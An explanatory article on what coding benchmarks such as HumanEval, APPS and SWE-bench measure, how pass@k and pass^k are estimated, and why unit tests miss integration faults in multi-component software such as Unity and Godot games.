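# What HumanEval, APPS and SWE-bench can and cannot show about multi-component software

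## What do HumanEval, APPS and SWE-bench ask a model to do, and what is a multi-component artifact?

HumanEval, APPS and SWE-bench are benchmarks for AI models that write code. Each is a fixed collection of programming tasks, with tests for each task that a computer can run automatically on the model's answer. A model's score is usually the share of tasks on which every test passes. HumanEval and APPS, both from 2021, contain small, self-contained problems, while SWE-bench, from 2023, requires models to repair large existing programs. AI companies use scores like these to promote new models, and customers use them to choose tools. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, thinks they rely on the scores more than the evidence justifies.

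People now also ask models for playable games, or for several cloud services that pass data to one another. Such software can fail even when each piece of code works on its own, because the pieces have to be joined correctly. How much a benchmark score shows about this kind of work depends a good deal on the benchmark's tasks.

### HumanEval

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval to measure Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. HumanEval has 164 Python problems. In each, the model receives a function's name, arguments and docstring (a short plain-English description at the top of the function) and writes the rest. Generation stops when the model starts something new, such as a second top-level function or a class, so an answer is almost guaranteed to be a single function.

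The grader (the whole procedure that turns a submission into a score) then runs the function against a handful of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. A unit test is a small program that calls one piece of code with a chosen input and checks the result. Task number 13 in the copy of the dataset that OpenAI publishes is short enough to give in full. The model sees the line `def greatest_common_divisor(a: int, b: int) -> int:`, which names the function and says that it takes two whole numbers and returns one. The docstring underneath asks for the largest number that divides both, and adds two worked examples: 3 and 5 should give 1, while 25 and 15 should give 5. The grader then runs these tests (the dataset has a placeholder where the function's name stands here):

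```python
assert greatest_common_divisor(3, 7) == 1
assert greatest_common_divisor(10, 15) == 5
assert greatest_common_divisor(49, 14) == 7
assert greatest_common_divisor(144, 60) == 12
```

Each `assert` line raises an error if the statement after it is false. The number on the right is the oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. The reference solution uses Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b until b is zero. A program that tried every number downwards from the smaller of the two would also pass. Benchmarks use tests so that different correct solutions can pass. Earlier work often scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

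This function takes all its input through `a` and `b` and only returns a number, without reading files or drawing anything on a screen. A few HumanEval tasks supply a helper function for the model to use, such as a palindrome checker. These tasks are about as close as the benchmark comes to requiring two pieces of code to work together.

### APPS

In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, including Codeforces, Kattis and AtCoder, and split them evenly into training and test sets. The test set has 1,000 introductory problems (counting the vowels in a string is typical), 3,000 at the level of a technical job interview and 1,000 from serious programming competitions. The average problem statement is 293 words long.

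Some APPS problems supply a function header and require a returned value, much as in HumanEval. Most of the test problems, as Chen and colleagues point out, require a whole program that reads text input and prints text output. One problem is to count the substrings of a string of digits that form an even number. Given 1234, the program should print 6. Each test case pairs an input with its expected output, and problems in the test half have 21.2 test cases on average. Hendrycks and colleagues removed any problem that relied on a picture, so all inputs and outputs are text.

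The APPS paper reports two scores. The test case average is the mean share of test cases passed, and strict accuracy is the share of problems on which a program passes every case. GPT-Neo, the best model in the paper's 2021 tests, passed about 10% of the cases but fully solved only 1.1% of the problems. Under strict accuracy, a program that handles twenty inputs and fails on another gets no credit. This is harsh, but probably closer to how the person who asked for the program would judge it.

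### SWE-bench

A repository is a folder that holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. GitHub is the best-known site for hosting repositories. Its users report bugs and request features by opening issues, and programmers propose changes through pull requests, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from changes that maintainers had already accepted. They gathered about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the fix, and discarded every case in which the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django, a framework for building websites.

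The model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but does not see the tests. It returns a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove. In the original experiments, a search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model answered once. Later systems mostly put the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it act as an agent, reading files, running commands and making edits over many steps. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4 results on a 300-task subset that range from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one.

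To grade a patch, the evaluation software restores the old repository, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has not broken working code. A patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

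One of OpenAI's examples comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. The issue reports that a function called `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test runs `kernS` on that expression and checks that it returns the right formula. A patch that fixed the crash but broke the handling of another expression covered by a pass-to-pass test would score zero. Jimenez and colleagues call this outcome "Breaking Resolved". The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the original pull request edited, so they can miss damage in distant parts of the code.

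SWE-bench is a repository-level benchmark, as the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes it, although people sometimes group it with function-level benchmarks such as HumanEval. The model has to find the fault among thousands of files and make a change that works with code elsewhere that calls the edited part. The largest human-written reference fix touches 31 files, but in the median task the fix changes about 15 lines inside one function, in a repository of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. One fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests check the fix.

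Some of the 2,294 tasks turned out to be unfair or impossible. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and in August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 whose descriptions and tests the reviewers found acceptable. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than fifteen minutes, and 45 would take more than an hour. Verified became the version AI companies usually quoted.

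### A fixed test suite decides

HumanEval, APPS and SWE-bench all count an answer as correct if it passes tests written before the model produced it. HumanEval's creators wrote its tests, APPS took its tests from contest websites, and SWE-bench uses tests written by the programmers who fixed the original issues. Grading depends only on these tests. Nobody reviews the quality of the code or uses the finished program to see whether it is what they wanted.

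So a pass means that the code behaved as expected on the tested inputs. That shows most of what there is to know about a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two integers, even though none of the four tests uses zero or a negative number. A pass shows less about a repository of 400,000 lines, and how much it shows depends heavily on how well the maintainers wrote their tests.

### Scores in 2026

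The best models now solve nearly all of HumanEval. Codex solved 28.8% of it in 2021 with one attempt per problem. The leaderboard site Codesota lists scores from spring 2026 of 97.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 96.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.1% for GPT-5. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by about four of the 164 problems. Satish Chandra, a Google engineer, suggests in Communications of the ACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* that models have become far more competent and that their training data perhaps also contained the answers. APPS is no longer much discussed. Codesota's *SWE-bench* (2026) marks it as saturated and reports that attention moved from APPS to HumanEval within a year.

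Scores rose more steeply on SWE-bench. Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, resolved 1.96% of the full set, and GPT-4o reached 33.2% on the easier Verified subset in August 2024. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models clustered around 80% on Verified early in 2026. In a comment that spring, mirrored by Qiksolve, the SWE-bench team credited Anthropic with 93.9%. By June the top dozen models scored between 80% and 95%, according to the web agency Digital Applied (2026). Small differences in that range deserve little weight, since scaffolds differ and not everyone runs the same tasks. The research group Epoch AI, for example, uses 484 of the 500 tasks for its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI, which made the Verified subset, retired it in February 2026.

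### Multi-component artifacts

A multi-component artifact is software that combines several kinds of parts, such as scripts, scene files, images, settings and services, and works only when they are connected correctly.

A small platform game made with Godot is a folder of files. Godot is a game engine, which is software that supplies what most games need, such as drawing, physics, sound and keyboard input. A project file specifies the scene that opens first and holds the input settings, which tie an action name like "jump" to a key. A scene is a set of objects that the engine loads together, such as a level or a menu, and Godot stores it in a text file as a tree of "nodes". The player's character might be one node, with a picture and an invisible collision shape attached beneath it. Scripts give the nodes their behaviour, and assets are the images and sounds.

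When the player presses the space bar, the engine finds in the input settings that this key means "jump". The character's script, which checks for "jump" many times a second, gives the character an upward speed. The physics system moves the character, the collision shape determines where it lands, and the engine draws it from an image file that the scene refers to by its location. One jump therefore uses every kind of file in the folder. If the settings call the action "Jump" and the script checks for "jump", each file is valid by itself, but the character stays on the ground.

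Unity, a commercial engine whose scripts are written in C#, is another example. A Unity scene contains objects, and each object has components, such as a position, a physical body or a script. The script for a lever can declare that it operates a door without specifying which one. The developer chooses the door in Unity's editor, usually by dragging it into a box. Unity saves the choice as an identifier in the scene file, so the C# code doesn't record which door the lever opens. A unit test of the lever's script would have to supply its own door, and would pass whether or not the lever in the scene was connected to one.

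The last case is cloud software with no visual output. Such software consists of services, separate programs that call one another over a network, so it depends heavily on configuration. A configuration is the set of values a program reads from outside its own code, such as network addresses, passwords, permissions and schedules. Kottamasu and colleagues built 100 tasks of this type. Each provides a database, a project-management application and a selection of other services, which may include a customer database, an online shop or an imitation of Amazon's cloud. In one task, the model has to fetch new contacts from the customer database, send each a welcome email through a mail server, and write the time of sending into the contact's record. The script can be short, but it has to reach both services with the right credentials, which the model must take from the configuration instead of writing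 them into the code. It also has to use the record format of a database that somebody else designed.

Most of what matters in a SWE-bench task is Python code that already fits together when the model receives it, and the maintainers have written tests that would catch at least some kinds of breakage. A model asked to make a new game starts with neither. It has to write the parts and connect them, in files of several formats, and many of those connections take effect only when the engine loads the project and someone plays it. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Django's repository has thousands of files, far more than a beginner's Godot game.

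## What exactly does pass@k measure?

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A benchmark score therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval, reported their results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions to a task passes all its tests. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Codex, their largest model, had a pass@1 of 28.8%, a pass@10 of 46.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3%.

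### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of solving a task on each attempt. It fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because p is unknown, evaluators must estimate pass@k from samples. The simplest way is to generate k solutions and check whether any of them passes, but this gives only a 0 or a 1 for each task, which is a very noisy estimate.

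Chen and colleagues generate more samples than they need, n of them (200 in their experiments), and count the number c that pass. They then work out what share of all the possible groups of k samples would contain at least one correct solution. It is easier to count the groups that contain none. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. A group has no correct solution only if all k members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. The estimate is therefore:

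```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

If fewer than k samples failed, every group of k includes a correct one, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

If a task has n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 21 of these contain only failures. So the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

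Putting the observed success rate, c/n = 0.3, straight into the formula for known p gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832, which is noticeably lower than the result from counting. This is equivalent to drawing five samples from the pool of ten and putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same failure can turn up twice. The calculation would be correct if p were known to be exactly 0.3, but 3 out of 10 is only an estimate, and the errors in such estimates don't cancel out when they go through this formula.

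To see why in a smaller case, let p be one half and let n and k both be 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The two samples contain no correct solution a quarter of the time, one half the time, and two a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.625. The counting formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to 0.75. The counting formula is unbiased for any n and k, meaning that its average equals the true value. Each group of k samples is a set of k independent attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k, and the expected fraction of groups that contain only failures is therefore also (1 − p)^k.

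The shortcut's error also depends on n. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, and that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. If two laboratories tested the same model with different numbers of samples, the one that drew more would get a higher score.

Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging across problems, because problems differ enormously in difficulty. If a single Codex sample had the average 28.8% chance of passing on every HumanEval problem, ten samples would have solved about 97% of the problems. The actual figure was 46.8%. Chen and colleagues print three problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten samples make success almost certain on the first, but raise the probability to about 0.84 on the second and only about 0.05 on the third.

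### At least one success, or nothing but successes

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an online shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. An airline can't make several attempts at changing a customer's flight and keep the best one, so the paper introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. Its estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), uses the same kind of counting as the one for pass@k, and gives the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

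For the task with three correct samples out of ten, there are 45 possible pairs. Of these, 21 contain two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.533. Only three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 3/45 = 0.067. With a single attempt, both measures equal 0.3. Pass@2 is useful to somebody who can recognise a good attempt and discard the bad one, such as a programmer who already has thorough tests. Pass^2 is more relevant to somebody who needs the software to work every time.

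On the shop tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Pass^8 is easy to confuse with pass@8, and *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) prints the 25% as "pass@8". That can't be right, because pass@8 is the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and extra attempts never lower that chance.

### Who picks the good attempt?

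A high pass@k is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the k attempts succeeded. HumanEval identifies the successful attempts by running unit tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each and 77.5% when the tests could select from 100 samples. Chen and colleagues also tried selecting without the tests, by taking the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or fragment of a word). This solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 samples depended on having the tests.

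A partial check can recover much of the gain from generating many programs. APPS problem statements include three worked examples, and Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs for each problem and kept the ones that got the examples right. Choosing one of the remaining programs per problem solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, compared with 4.1% without the filter. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 1,000 programs passed the benchmark's tests gave 25.0%.

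Few people who ask for a game or a set of cloud services have anything like those three examples. To choose among five versions of a platform game, they would have to play all five, and some faults only appear on the last level. pass@1 is closer to their situation than pass@5, because they would have to do a lot of work to benefit from having five versions.

The choice of k also affects which temperature evaluators use, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts help when only one has to work. A published pass@100 may therefore come from a temperature that would give a worse pass@1.

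### When one attempt takes hours

Chen and colleagues justify repeated sampling partly because it roughly imitates how programmers work, by trying something, finding a bug and trying again. An agent does this within a single attempt, so its pass@1 already includes some of the trial and error that a large k was meant to represent. Large values of k also require many runs. At 200 samples per task, one agent would need 100,000 runs to cover the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

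Most evaluators run each task once. To measure how much this matters, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds, with ten runs of the whole benchmark per configuration. Scores from single runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that, at the typical level of variation, it takes about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a real improvement of two points, and 36 to detect an improvement of one point, and many announced improvements are no bigger than that.

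Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help. In one pair of such runs on a Django issue, the model's outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. In one run, the model then searched a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, breaking the syntax. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

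The best configuration reported in detail, Mistral's Devstral-2 in a minimal scaffold, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 (at least one of five runs passes) of 76.2% and a pass^5 (all five pass) of 49.1%. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 means that five runs would be expected to produce a mixture of passes and failures on about 27% of tasks. The agent was reliable on roughly half the tasks and failed all five attempts on nearly a quarter.

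The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which evaluators can still achieve for runs like these but have to arrange. An agent can leave files, database records or running programs behind, and a second attempt that starts with them in place is a different task. Khanal and colleagues gave every run a fresh copy of the working folder for this reason. Attempts can also share conditions that nobody reset, such as an overloaded server. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on good days and 10% on bad days, and the two are equally common. Its average is 50%, and independent attempts would give a pass^2 of 0.25 and a pass@2 of 0.75. If both attempts always fall on the same day, pass^2 rises to 0.41 and pass@2 drops to 0.59. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that shared conditions can only raise pass^k above the value for independent attempts, and suggests treating a large gap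 as a warning sign. The comparison has to be made task by task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same gap across a whole benchmark.

The assumption that every attempt either passes or fails is harder to maintain for long runs. Many agent benchmarks award graded scores, so someone has to decide which scores count as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, sets the passing score at 0.75 out of 1. Thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 hardly changed the ranking of models by pass^3, but at 0.90 the rank correlation with the original order fell to 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order). The pass@k formula works with any pass criterion, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a game passed a thorough test suite or merely started without crashing.

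Averaging over tasks also gives every task the same weight. This is reasonable for HumanEval's 164 short functions. In SWE-bench, however, a one-line correction counts as much as a change to 31 files, and 37% of the tasks come from Django, so the overall score depends heavily on performance on Django.

### Full marks or partial credit

pass@k needs a verdict on each attempt, and HumanEval, APPS's strict accuracy and SWE-bench all reach it by requiring every test to pass. SWE-bench's name for the resulting score is the resolved rate. The alternative is to give credit for the share of tests passed, as in the test case average that Hendrycks and colleagues report alongside strict accuracy.

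The table compares the two methods on an imaginary game with ten tests, one per feature, and on the median SWE-bench task, which has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

| Submission | Tests passed | All-or-nothing score | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty game project | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Game that works except for the pause menu | 9 of 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Game whose start button does not open the first level | 9 of 10 | 0 | 90% |
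| Complete game | 10 of 10 | 1 | 100% |
| SWE-bench patch with no effect | 51 of 52 | 0 | 98% |

All-or-nothing scoring gives zero both to a game that lacks only a pause menu and to an empty folder. This matters more as tasks grow, because a larger system has more places where a single fault can occur, and if every model scores near zero, the benchmark can't show which is closer to succeeding. Partial credit distinguishes the game from the empty folder, but it can give a game that won't start the same 90% as the one without a pause menu. It also gives credit to a patch that does nothing, because the tests for existing behaviour already passed.

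Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 patches by Claude 2 according to which tests passed. Only 110 resolved the issue. Another 471 were "No-Ops", which passed every pass-to-pass test but no fail-to-pass test, and 436 fixed nothing and broke something. The remaining 61 passed some or all of the fail-to-pass tests but still did not resolve the issue. Partial credit for passing tests would have raised the scores of the 471 No-Ops while helping to identify only 61 near misses.

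Scoring by the average share of test cases passed can reverse a comparison based on fully solved problems. Both GPT-2 models in the APPS paper passed a larger share of test cases on interview problems than on introductory ones, but fully solved fewer of the interview problems. The smaller model passed 5.6% of cases on introductory problems and 6.9% on interview problems, while its strict accuracy fell from 1.0% to 0.3%. Some problems have only "YES" and "NO" as possible answers, so a program that always prints "YES" can pass many cases without computing anything. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the average because strict scores in 2021 were too low to show progress, and they expected later research to drop it, as Chen and colleagues immediately did.

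Weighting the parts of a task by importance is a possible compromise. Khanal and colleagues divided each of 396 tasks into three to six subtasks with weights summing to 1, because they consider an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks better than one that completes only one. One of their tasks is to repair a program that queries its database far too often. An agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the test suite. It could therefore score 0.80 with a program that fails its tests, which seems generous. Whoever sets the weights has to guess how much a user would value an unfinished repair.

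The weighted scores added little on average. Across ten open-weight models, the mean weighted score was 0.81 against a pass@1 of 0.76 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, and 0.61 against 0.51 on tasks that take half an hour to two hours. Partial credit is probably most useful for finding out why attempts failed. The categories that Jimenez and colleagues used can be used for this without combining everything into one number.

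### *Beyond Pass@k*

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) describes how evaluators of coding agents sometimes miscalculate pass@k by counting unit tests as attempts. They run the agent once, set n to the number of tests and set c to the number that passed. An agent that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets 1.000, even though both submissions failed. Tests of one program are not separate attempts at writing it, and a single missing import can make all of them fail.

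The proposed "reliability@k" metric is the estimator of Chen and colleagues, with n as the number of complete runs and c as the number of runs that fully succeed. The name is unfortunate because, for k above 1, the metric still measures the chance of at least one success, whereas pass^k measures reliability in the everyday sense.

To show the size of the error, Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents on ten tasks with eight runs each. A random number generator, rather than code written by a model, determined the share of tests passed in each run, and a run counted as successful if that share reached 0.95. For k = 5, the mistaken method gave the three agents scores of 0.975, 0.965 and 0.959, while the correct method gave 0.125, 0 and 0. The ranking did not change. The correct scores imply that only two of the 240 simulated runs succeeded, so the gap is largely a result of how the simulation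 was set up.

That also weakens another of the paper's results, that a score from one run is a poor substitute for repeated runs. The single-run score had a rank correlation of 0.417 with reliability@5, but reliability@5 was zero for 28 of the 30 agent-task pairs. Bjarnason and colleagues provide much better evidence for repeating runs. It is also unclear how widespread the mistake is, because Jiang and colleagues test the implementation in their own evaluation framework, CodeBench.

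They also ran a small trial with a real agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. It made one attempt at each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks from Astropy, a library for astronomers, and could not run any tests itself. On average its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests, but it resolved only one of the five tasks. One patch passed 644 of 646 tests but failed the two that checked the requested change. Five tasks from one repository can't establish how good the agent is, but that patch is a real example of the problem in the last row of the table.

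### Efficiency, maintainability and security

Even a correctly calculated pass@k leaves out anything the tests do not check. Tests usually check efficiency only through a time limit, so a slow method and a fast one get the same score if the limit is generous or the inputs are small. When Chen and colleagues ran Codex on APPS with a three-second limit, it solved 3.7% of the interview problems with 1,000 attempts at each. Counting programs that made no errors but ran out of time on some test would have raised this to 7.9%.

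*COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) scored efficiency and code quality separately on 50 programming-contest problems. Its efficiency tests used inputs close to the maximum size, with time limits based on expert solutions. Claude Opus 4 passed 72.2% of the correctness tests but only 35.4% of the efficiency tests, while OpenAI's o4-mini-high passed 95.6% and 93.0%. For quality, an analysis program checked for problems such as duplicated code, deep nesting and poor naming. Its ratings had almost no correlation with correctness (0.089, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). However, all three models tested averaged about 90 out of 100, and ratings that vary so little may not correlate with much. The programs were also short, and maintainability matters more in a game or a group of services that people will keep changing for years.

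Security is hard to add to a score. Jiang and colleagues tried a version of reliability@k that counts a run only if the code passes its tests and gets at least 0.80 from a security scanner. They tested three agent set-ups, two based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one on GPT-4o, on ten tasks. Half of the tasks invited unsafe code, for example by asking for a program that runs shell commands. The scores were identical with and without the security condition. The scanner checks for seven dangerous patterns and deducts one seventh for each one it finds, so a program with one of them still scores 0.86 and meets the threshold.

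## Which faults in a multi-component artifact can tests of single functions not see?

Unit tests can miss many faults, such as a lever in a game that is not connected to its door. A very small game can show the main kinds of these faults.

Liu and Tatar (2026), in *Mage*, tested how well AI models could recreate 26 simple games made with Unity. In one of them, "Ownership", the player steers a large blue box with the W, A, S and D keys. There are eight small white boxes on the screen, and each turns blue when the player touches it. The player wins by owning all eight, and there is no way to lose. In a slightly simplified version, the game has these parts:

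| Part | Where it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Movement script | Code | Turns a direction into a new position |
| Collision script | Code | Turns a touched box blue and adds one to the count |
| Win counter | Code | Ends the game when the count reaches eight |
| Tags | Scene file | Label the blue box as "Player" |
| Physics components | Scene file | Give each box a shape that the engine can check for contact |
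| Camera | Scene file | Sets which area appears on the screen |
| Input settings | Project settings | Tie the four keys to directions |
| Entry scene | Project settings | Sets which scene loads first |

A unit test can call only the three scripts. The collision script, which belongs on every white box, contains the function below. Unity runs it when another object enters the white box, passing that object as `other`.

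```csharp
void OnTriggerEnter2D(Collider2D other)
{
    if (other.CompareTag("Player") && !owned)
    {
        owned = true;
        sprite.color = Color.blue;
        WinCounter.count++;
    }
}
```

A developer could write sensible unit tests for all three scripts. One test calls the movement function with a direction of right, a speed of 5 units a second and a time of 0.1 seconds, and checks that the box moves 0.5 units to the right. Another creates a white box and a stand-in player with the tag "Player", calls `OnTriggerEnter2D` directly, and checks that the box turns blue and the count rises to one. A second call should leave the count at one, because the player already owns the box. The last test sets the count to seven and then to eight, and checks that the game is won only at eight.

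### Breaking the game without failing a test

Suppose the developer forgets to tag the blue box. According to Unity's *Tags*, a tag is a word that developers assign to an object so that scripts can identify it. Objects are "Untagged" by default, so the box's tag doesn't match the one the collision script checks for, and the player drives over the white boxes without any effect. The unit test still passes because it creates its own player with the right tag.

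A Unity collision script does nothing until it is attached to an object in the scene. If a game should end when the count reaches eight white boxes, but only seven of them have the script, the count stops at seven and the game never ends. A test of the script doesn't detect the missing attachment, because the test creates its own box and attaches the script to it.

If the input settings leave out the D key, the player can't move right and can't reach any white box to the right of the starting point. The movement function works correctly when a test gives it the direction "right", but no key in the game produces that direction.

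Two other settings can stop the engine from detecting contact. The first setting is the Layer Collision Matrix, a grid of tick-boxes that determines which layers of objects can collide. In the example in Unity's *Layer-based collision detection*, objects collide only with others on their own layer, so a player on layer 1 would pass through boxes on layer 2. Unity has a separate grid for 2D physics, so a developer can also change the wrong one. The second setting is Rigidbody2D, a component that puts an object under the control of the physics system. According to Unity's *MonoBehaviour.OnTriggerEnter2D(Collider2D)*, the engine reports this kind of contact only if one of the two colliding shapes has a Rigidbody2D attached. If either setting is wrong, the physics system never runs the collision function. The unit test can still pass because it calls the function directly.

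The camera can make a game practically unwinnable while everything else works. Suppose the player must touch eight boxes to win, but the camera shows only the area from x = −9 to x = 9 and the eighth box is at x = 30. Both settings are valid, and the box would turn blue if the player reached it. But the player sees only seven boxes, touches them all, and doesn't win. No function takes both the camera's view and the box's position as input, so no unit test compares them.

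Other faults appear only when the player starts a second game. Suppose the count is a static variable, which keeps its value when the scene reloads. A player who restarts after owning five boxes will win after touching three more, and one who restarts after winning will win again immediately. Even if the counter has a reset function that passes its own test, the fault remains if the restart button doesn't call it. Unity warns that the same problem can occur in the editor, where static variables keep their values between runs if an option called domain reloading is off. The original game's win function also stops the game's clock, so a restart button added later must start the clock again.

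A unit test replaces a part's surroundings with ones the tester chose. That makes it quick and precise, but it can't show whether the real surroundings match.

### Why the code is not enough

The result of `greatest_common_divisor` depends only on its arguments. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a game's behaviour also depends on its scene structure, assets, input, physics, rendering and project settings. In the eight-box game, Unity calls `OnTriggerEnter2D` rather than the game's own code, and the conditions for that call are in Unity's manual, not in the script. The compiler would report a misspelled variable, but it treats "Player" as ordinary text and doesn't compare it with the scene file, so it would miss a mismatch between them.

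Even when code builds the whole scene, it still depends on the engine's rules. Liu and Tatar had models write a single C# file that builds the scene when the game starts, using a one-pixel image for each object. By default, Unity fits 100 pixels into one unit, so a box would be a hundredth of a unit wide. On a screen 1,080 pixels high that shows ten units, the box would be about one pixel wide. The code would compile and run, but the screen would look empty. Liu and Tatar included a rule about this in every prompt.

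Behaviour also depends on what happened earlier. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats a test as a sequence of stimuli and responses. The stimuli include typed input, configuration settings, the contents of a database and system resets. A HumanEval test is about the shortest possible sequence, with one call and one returned value. Finding the restart fault takes a longer sequence, in which the test starts the game, touches some boxes, restarts, touches one more and checks that the count is one.

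Tests of single functions can also miss timing faults. Unity normally updates its physics 50 times a second, so an object moving at 25 units a second travels half a unit between updates. If the object and its target are each 0.2 units wide, the object can pass its target without overlapping it at any update. The movement function returns correct positions and the collision function would respond correctly to a collision, but the engine never detects one.

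### The oracle problem

It can also be hard to specify what correct behaviour is. Every correct greatest-common-divisor function returns 12 for 144 and 60, but a request for a game in which the player owns eight boxes has many correct results, with the boxes in different places and the player moving at different speeds. The difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect is called the oracle problem. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" if determining their correct output is impossible or takes impractical effort.

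Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by how the oracle determines whether a program behaved correctly. In 317 of them, the oracle uses a formal specification, which for the eight-box game might include the rule that a win message appears when the player owns the eighth box. In another 245, it is derived from other information, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between runs (touching the boxes in a different order should still win). A further 76 rely on behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. The remaining 56 deal with the lack of an automated oracle, which usually means that a person has to judge the result.

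Barr and colleagues also define soundness and completeness for oracles. An oracle is sound if every behaviour it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct behaviour. A crash check on the eight-box game is not sound, because a missing tag ruins the game without crashing it. The check then passes work that does not do what was asked, which is a false acceptance. A test that requires every white box to be exactly where it was in the original game is not complete, because it would fail some work that does what was asked, which is a false rejection.

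Writing a reasonable specification for a game this simple isn't hard, but applying it to a game the tester has never seen is harder. HumanEval's tests can call the model's function because the task fixes its name and arguments. A test that searches the scene for eight objects called "WhiteBox" would reject a good game whose objects are called "Target". The task description could specify the names, but each such requirement removes some of the freedom that a request for a game normally leaves.

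### Weyuker's axioms

Testing theorists described the general problem decades ago. In *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) proposed axioms that any sensible rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough should satisfy. She examined five existing rules and found that only two satisfied all the axioms. Two of the axioms concern how testing a program's parts relates to testing the whole program.

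Under the anticomposition axiom, tests that are adequate for each of two parts may be inadequate for the two together. This is partly because tests can run every path through each part without running every combination of paths. Suppose one part of the game handles either a keyboard or a gamepad, and another sets up either a first game or a restarted one. Two tests, one with a keyboard in a first game and one with a gamepad in a restarted game, run every path through each part. But they cover only two of the four combinations, so they would miss a fault that occurs only when a keyboard user restarts. With ten such parts, two tests could still run every path through each part, but they would cover only two of 1,024 combinations. The problem is worse when parts call each other repeatedly, because each can change the data that the other receives next.

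Conversely, under the antidecomposition axiom, tests that are adequate for a whole program may be inadequate for one of its parts, because the program may never use everything the part can do. Somebody who plays the eight-box game to the end sees how the collision script responds to the player, but not how it would respond to an enemy. A developer who reuses the script in a game with enemies therefore needs new tests.

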